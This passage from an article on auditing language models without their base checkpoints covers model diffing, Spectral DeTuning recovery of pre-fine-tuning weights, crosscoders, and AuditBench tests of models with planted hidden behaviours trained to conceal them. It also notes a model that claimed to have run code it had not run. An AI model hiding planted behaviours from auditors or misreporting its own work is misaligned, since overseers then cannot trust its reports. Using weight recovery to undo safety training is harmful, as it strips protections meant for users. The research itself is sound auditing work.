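Working on site does less to protect secrets, since the evaluator still learns them, so developers try to control what evaluators publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over publication because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation described in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR accepts no payment for its assessments (*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*), but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models.

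A developer can have a legitimate reason to remove a training recipe from a report, but it has a much weaker reason to remove the fact that an evaluator found a hidden behaviour. An agreement could let the company withhold technical details while guaranteeing the evaluator's right to publish its conclusions and methods and to disclose any access the company refused.

The report should also name the checkpoints that the evaluator compared. Martino Lena argues that developers make important choices about safety testing, such as when to stop, without having to disclose them as choices. The choice of reference checkpoint is one of these, and readers can't judge a clean result without knowing which checkpoint was used.

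## Substitutes: other reference models and methods that need none

A researcher who can't get a pretrained base has to compare the released model with something else or examine it without a reference. Rebuilding the base from the released model, as Morris did for gpt-oss-20b, leaves much of the developer's post-training in place. The other substitutes have different weaknesses, which tend to grow as the reference differs more from the missing base.

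### Earlier and sibling releases

The closest available model is often another release from the same developer. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a September 2025 preview, using only their written answers. The preview put tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version, and used mathematical typesetting about twice as often. Google had not documented either change.

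Google DeepMind's interpretability team found differences more relevant to safety with "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts and send them to both versions of a model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to explain how to make a weapon, it often added an unrequested suicide helpline. Gemini 3 Pro offered one only if the user mentioned self-harm.

Comparing two releases misses whatever they have in common. Suppose a base model flatters users in 5% of its answers, and two successive releases built on it do so in 30% and 32%. The comparison shows a rise of two percentage points, although post-training added at least 25 to each. Any difference it does show could come from any stage of training, as with Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.

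A smaller model from the same generation may have a public base even if the larger one doesn't. For example, a researcher could study post-training on Qwen3-14B instead of Qwen3-32B, but the results would apply to the 32B model only if Alibaba had post-trained both in much the same way.

### Recovering a parent from its fine-tunes

Several fine-tunes of one model can contain enough information to reconstruct that model. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, do this with a method called Spectral DeTuning. It works on LoRA fine-tunes whose owners have merged the LoRA update into the main weights. Each fine-tuned matrix is then

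W_i = W + M_i,

where W is the parent's matrix and M_i is a change of low rank, meaning that it has only a few directions. The method sees only the fine-tuned matrices and looks for a single W that explains them all:

1. Average the fine-tuned matrices to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each fine-tuned matrix and keep only the r largest directions of the result, where r is the rank of the LoRA update. This estimates each M_i.
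3. Subtract each estimated M_i from its fine-tuned matrix, and average the results to get a better guess at W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the parent matrix has 5, 5 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each of three fine-tunes adds 3 to a different diagonal entry. Their diagonals are (8, 5, 5), (5, 8, 5) and (5, 5, 8), so the first guess, their average, is (6, 6, 6). Subtracting it from the first fine-tune leaves (2, −1, −1). The largest direction is (2, 0, 0), and removing that from the fine-tune gives (6, 5, 5). Doing the same for the other two and averaging the results gives (5.33, 5.33, 5.33). The next round gives 5.11 for each entry, and each further round removes two-thirds of the remaining error.

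The method also requires the LoRA rank, r, of each fine-tune. Subtracting one fine-tune's weights from another's cancels the parent's weights, and the rank of the difference is at most the sum of the two LoRA ranks. Horwitz and colleagues combined these limits across many pairs and found the correct ranks in every test. The same subtraction can identify a fine-tune that came from a different parent, because the difference then has full rank.

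One method recovered the image generator Stable Diffusion almost exactly from five fine-tunes on a public marketplace. For Mistral 7B, it needed 12 models fine-tuned on example answers or eight trained with DPO. In the DPO test, the typical squared error in the weights was about 10⁻²², compared with 10⁻¹⁰ when an ordinary fine-tune was used as a guess at the base model.

This method recovers only the checkpoint that the fine-tunes started from, which is usually a public chat model. People who fine-tune gpt-oss-20b, for example, start from OpenAI's release or something derived from it, so the method would at best return a file that anyone can download. Horwitz and colleagues present the method as an attack that could undo safety training, but it could recover a hidden base only if the developer had released several versions of that base, each post-trained with LoRA. In 2024 they knew of no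 language model released that way. Even with such a release, if every version had learned the same refusals through the same weight change, the method couldn't separate that change from the base weights. It also doesn't cover full fine-tuning, which can change the weights in many directions at once.

The method could be more useful for replacing a missing immediate parent. If a company withdrew a chat model, an auditor could recover it from merged LoRA fine-tunes that remained online and use it to check other fine-tunes.

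The later *LoREnc* (2026) defends against weight recovery by encrypting a model and its LoRA updates. In its tests, the recovered weights stayed far from the originals even when the attacker had many updates. Other researchers have tried to establish which model descends from which. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tests one such method, MoTHeR, on image models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that the collection being analysed includes every model in the family tree. These methods might identify an upload's parent among available models, but they can't supply a missing one.

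### A model from another family

Subtracting the weights of models from different developers is meaningless, but a crosscoder can still compare their activations.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Jiralerspong and Bricken, compares Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features, so theirs reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each model and shares the other 90%. It reconstructs Llama's activations using only the Llama and shared features, and Qwen's using only the Qwen and shared features.

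The two models also split text into tokens differently. For example, "1989" might be one token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. The program reads both sequences together, and where the next tokens don't match, it extends whichever stretch is shorter until the two stretches match. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each stretch, because those activations should reflect the whole stretch. This worked for 992 of 1,000 sample texts. Most failures were conversations, often with unusual characters such as curly quotation marks.

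The crosscoder found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the feature led to a more truthful answer, while amplifying it produced propaganda. Narrower Qwen features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

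Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the features in several ways:

- They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate each feature into the other model, and steered both models. A language model judge rated how similar the effects were. All the political features got the highest score for being specific to one model.
- They steered with the two main features on 30 prompts each. Both had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other.
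- They tried prompts about other countries. Amplifying the features still produced text about the Chinese Communist Party or the United States, so the features don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.
- They repeated the training. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but the narrower Qwen features appeared in only two or three.

The researchers had expected political differences because of earlier work on censorship in Chinese models. They were more surprised to find, when comparing gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a gpt-oss feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also found a Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, but this isn't a fully independent confirmation,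 since DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

An outsider can thus learn something about gpt-oss-20b's internals without its base. But as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, the method doesn't determine where a feature came from. The copyright feature may result from OpenAI's post-training, but only a comparison with an earlier checkpoint could confirm that. A feature found in only one model may also reflect how that model represents an idea, since the other may represent the same idea differently. Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to one model matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, so researchers have to filter and test them. And if both developers trained the same undesirable behaviour into their models, the crosscoder would probably classify it as shared.

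### Comparing written answers

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested two ways of comparing two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, for example that one model gives more dangerous advice. The other method feeds all the answers to a third model with a sparse autoencoder, and builds hypotheses from features that are active more often on one model's answers. A judge model then checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. It records how often the behaviour appears and, when it does, how often the hypothesis is right about which model shows it.

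The two methods scored about the same on both measures, but the simpler one usually gave more useful descriptions of the differences. For example, it reported that the Gemini preview used tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Both detected harmful advice in a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial tips. The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of answers, but it identified the right model every time it applied. Only the simpler method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

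Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model any reason to reveal this assumption, and its answers never stated it. Google DeepMind's agents could choose their own prompts but also missed it. They correctly reported that the altered model wrote shorter answers and no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations, but these side effects drew attention away from the planted behaviour.

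Both studies compared the altered Gemma with the original chat model, so a better reference would not have solved the problem. The difficulty was finding a prompt that revealed the assumption, such as a question about what to wear to a wedding.

### Olmo 3 as a stand-in

Researchers can also study a different model whose developer has published everything. With Olmo 3, they can compare any two stages of training, then consider whether the results also apply to a model whose base is unavailable.

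Results about what is possible should carry over best to other models. If preference tuning gives Olmo 3 a habit that later reinforcement learning doesn't remove, auditors have good reason to look for the same thing elsewhere. Which habits a model has, and how often they appear, probably depend much more on the developer's data and methods. For example, Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of some conversations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that did not find this in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct or Qwen3-32B. Studying only Olmo would therefore have given auditors no reason to look for it in Gemma.

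Size is another limitation, since the larger DeepSeek V4 has 50 times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3 models. Developers of the most capable models may also use far more reinforcement learning, which could change a model in ways that Olmo's post-training doesn't.

Researchers could also use Olmo to test substitutes other than a rebuilt base. They could audit Olmo 3.1 with a sibling as the reference, then repeat the audit with the true base to count the real changes the sibling missed and the false ones it introduced. An auditor could then use the same kind of substitute on a model whose base is missing and have some idea of its error rate.

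### Measuring the loss without a reference

*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) measured how much accuracy one kind of audit loses without the earlier checkpoint. The audit tests whether a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data, and is designed for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of from left to right.

They fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA-8B-Base and Dream-v0-Base-7B, separately on each of six sources, including Wikipedia and GitHub, using 1,000 documents per source. The audit had to distinguish the 1,000 training documents from 1,000 others from the same source. In this experiment, each fine-tuned model's immediate parent was the pretrained base.

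With the parent available, the audit picks the 64 tokens in a document that should be hardest for the parent to predict, hides them all at once, and measures how much more probability the fine-tuned model gives the correct tokens than the parent does. The average AUROC was 0.902 for LLaDA and 0.942 for Dream, where guessing scores 0.5. Without the parent, the audit measures how strongly the fine-tuned model favors the correct tokens over its own alternatives, and the average AUROC fell to 0.609 for LLaDA and 0.638 for Dream.

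Those two versions use different scoring rules, so the missing checkpoint might not explain the whole loss. A closer comparison kept the tokens chosen with the parent's help but scored them using only the fine-tuned model. Its AUROC was even lower, at 0.562 and 0.618. Subtracting the parent's scores therefore accounts for most of the method's accuracy, because it separates text the model has trained on from text that is easy to predict.

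Jun and No also replaced the parent's scores with scores from related models. The table shows the results for LLaDA, including the share of training documents the audit found when it wrongly flagged 1% of documents not used in training.

| Reference for scoring | AUROC | Training documents found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact parent, LLaDA-8B-Base | 0.902 | 46.6% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.695 | 6.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.695 | 6.7% |
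| Smaller distilled model | 0.605 | 2.3% |
| None, with the other scoring rule | 0.609 | 2–3% |

A sibling model was better than no reference but lost most of the benefit, and the distilled model was no better than having none. This is because any difference between the substitute and the true parent directly changes the score. The next table shows an example with one token from a training document and one from a new document. Each score is the logarithm of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the reference's.

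| | Training document | New document |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the parent | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the fine-tuned model | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the sibling | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Score against the parent | 0.18 | 0 |
| Score against the sibling | −0.22 | 0.22 |

The training document correctly scores higher when the parent is the reference, but lower when the sibling is. Averaging over 64 tokens removes some of this noise, but evidently not enough. Hurtado's audit for removed refusals was less affected by a wrong reference in its one test, probably because removing refusals makes a large change in a single direction, while training on one document among 1,000 changes very little.

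Even the right reference model can't help if training has left almost no trace. With the exact parent as the reference, the AUROC for LLaDA was only 0.526 after one pass through the fine-tuning data and 0.732 after two. The main results come from models trained for about three or four passes.

### Auditing the model by itself

AuditBench, from Sheshadri and colleagues, shows how much an auditor can learn from the suspect model alone. An AI agent investigates a version of Llama 3.3 70B that has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The agent then makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right.

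| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The best text-based tools did better overall than tools that read or change activations, including sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles", which are models that describe another model's activations in words.

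The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Raw-text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker concealment training. The benefit largely disappeared when the model had learned it from example conversations and had stronger concealment training. Real post-training relies heavily on example conversations, so the lower figures may be more realistic.

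Google DeepMind compared diffing with a single-model audit by giving an agent either two models or one, with nearly identical instructions. The researchers had planted subtle behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts. For example, when the prompt mentioned an animal, the model might write answers about 10% longer than usual or indent its Python code by two spaces instead of four. The agent with both models almost always scored higher.

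In one case, the agent with two models noticed the different indentation, but not that animals triggered it. The agent with one model reported that the model named nearly every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby, which may well have been true but wasn't the planted behaviour. Two-space indentation is common in Python, so it looks odd only to someone who knows that the original model used four spaces.

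The researchers chose subtle behaviours because single-model agents had often detected the more obvious ones in earlier tests. A reference therefore helps most with changes that look normal on their own. But in this comparison, the reference differed from the tested model only in the planted behaviour. A sibling release would differ in many other ways, and the agent might never examine the important difference.

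Limited-parameter fine-tuning, from Kane and colleagues, tests whether a model already has a suspected behaviour. Like contrastive weight steering, it starts from the released model and needs no earlier checkpoint. The auditor fine-tunes the model on obvious examples of the behaviour, but updates only a random 3% to 25% of the weights that training would normally adjust. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should need only a small change to show it everywhere. The auditor then divides the behaviour's score after this restricted training by its score after unrestricted training. A result near 1 suggests that the behaviour was already there.

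Kane and colleagues applied this to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has no published base. Other researchers had searched a huge number of prompts and found some that made the model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trainable, the result was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

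The auditor still needs something to compare with, but other behaviours can serve as controls. In a test on five models with planted behaviours and no control model, this approach identified the right behaviour for four. It failed on the model that did only part of a task, probably because restricted training couldn't teach that behaviour well to any of the five models.

The method also requires the auditor to suspect a behaviour and write examples of it. It can't tell whether the model learned a habit in pretraining or in the developer's post-training. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit, so it isn't clear how often it would find something that a good set of prompts would miss.
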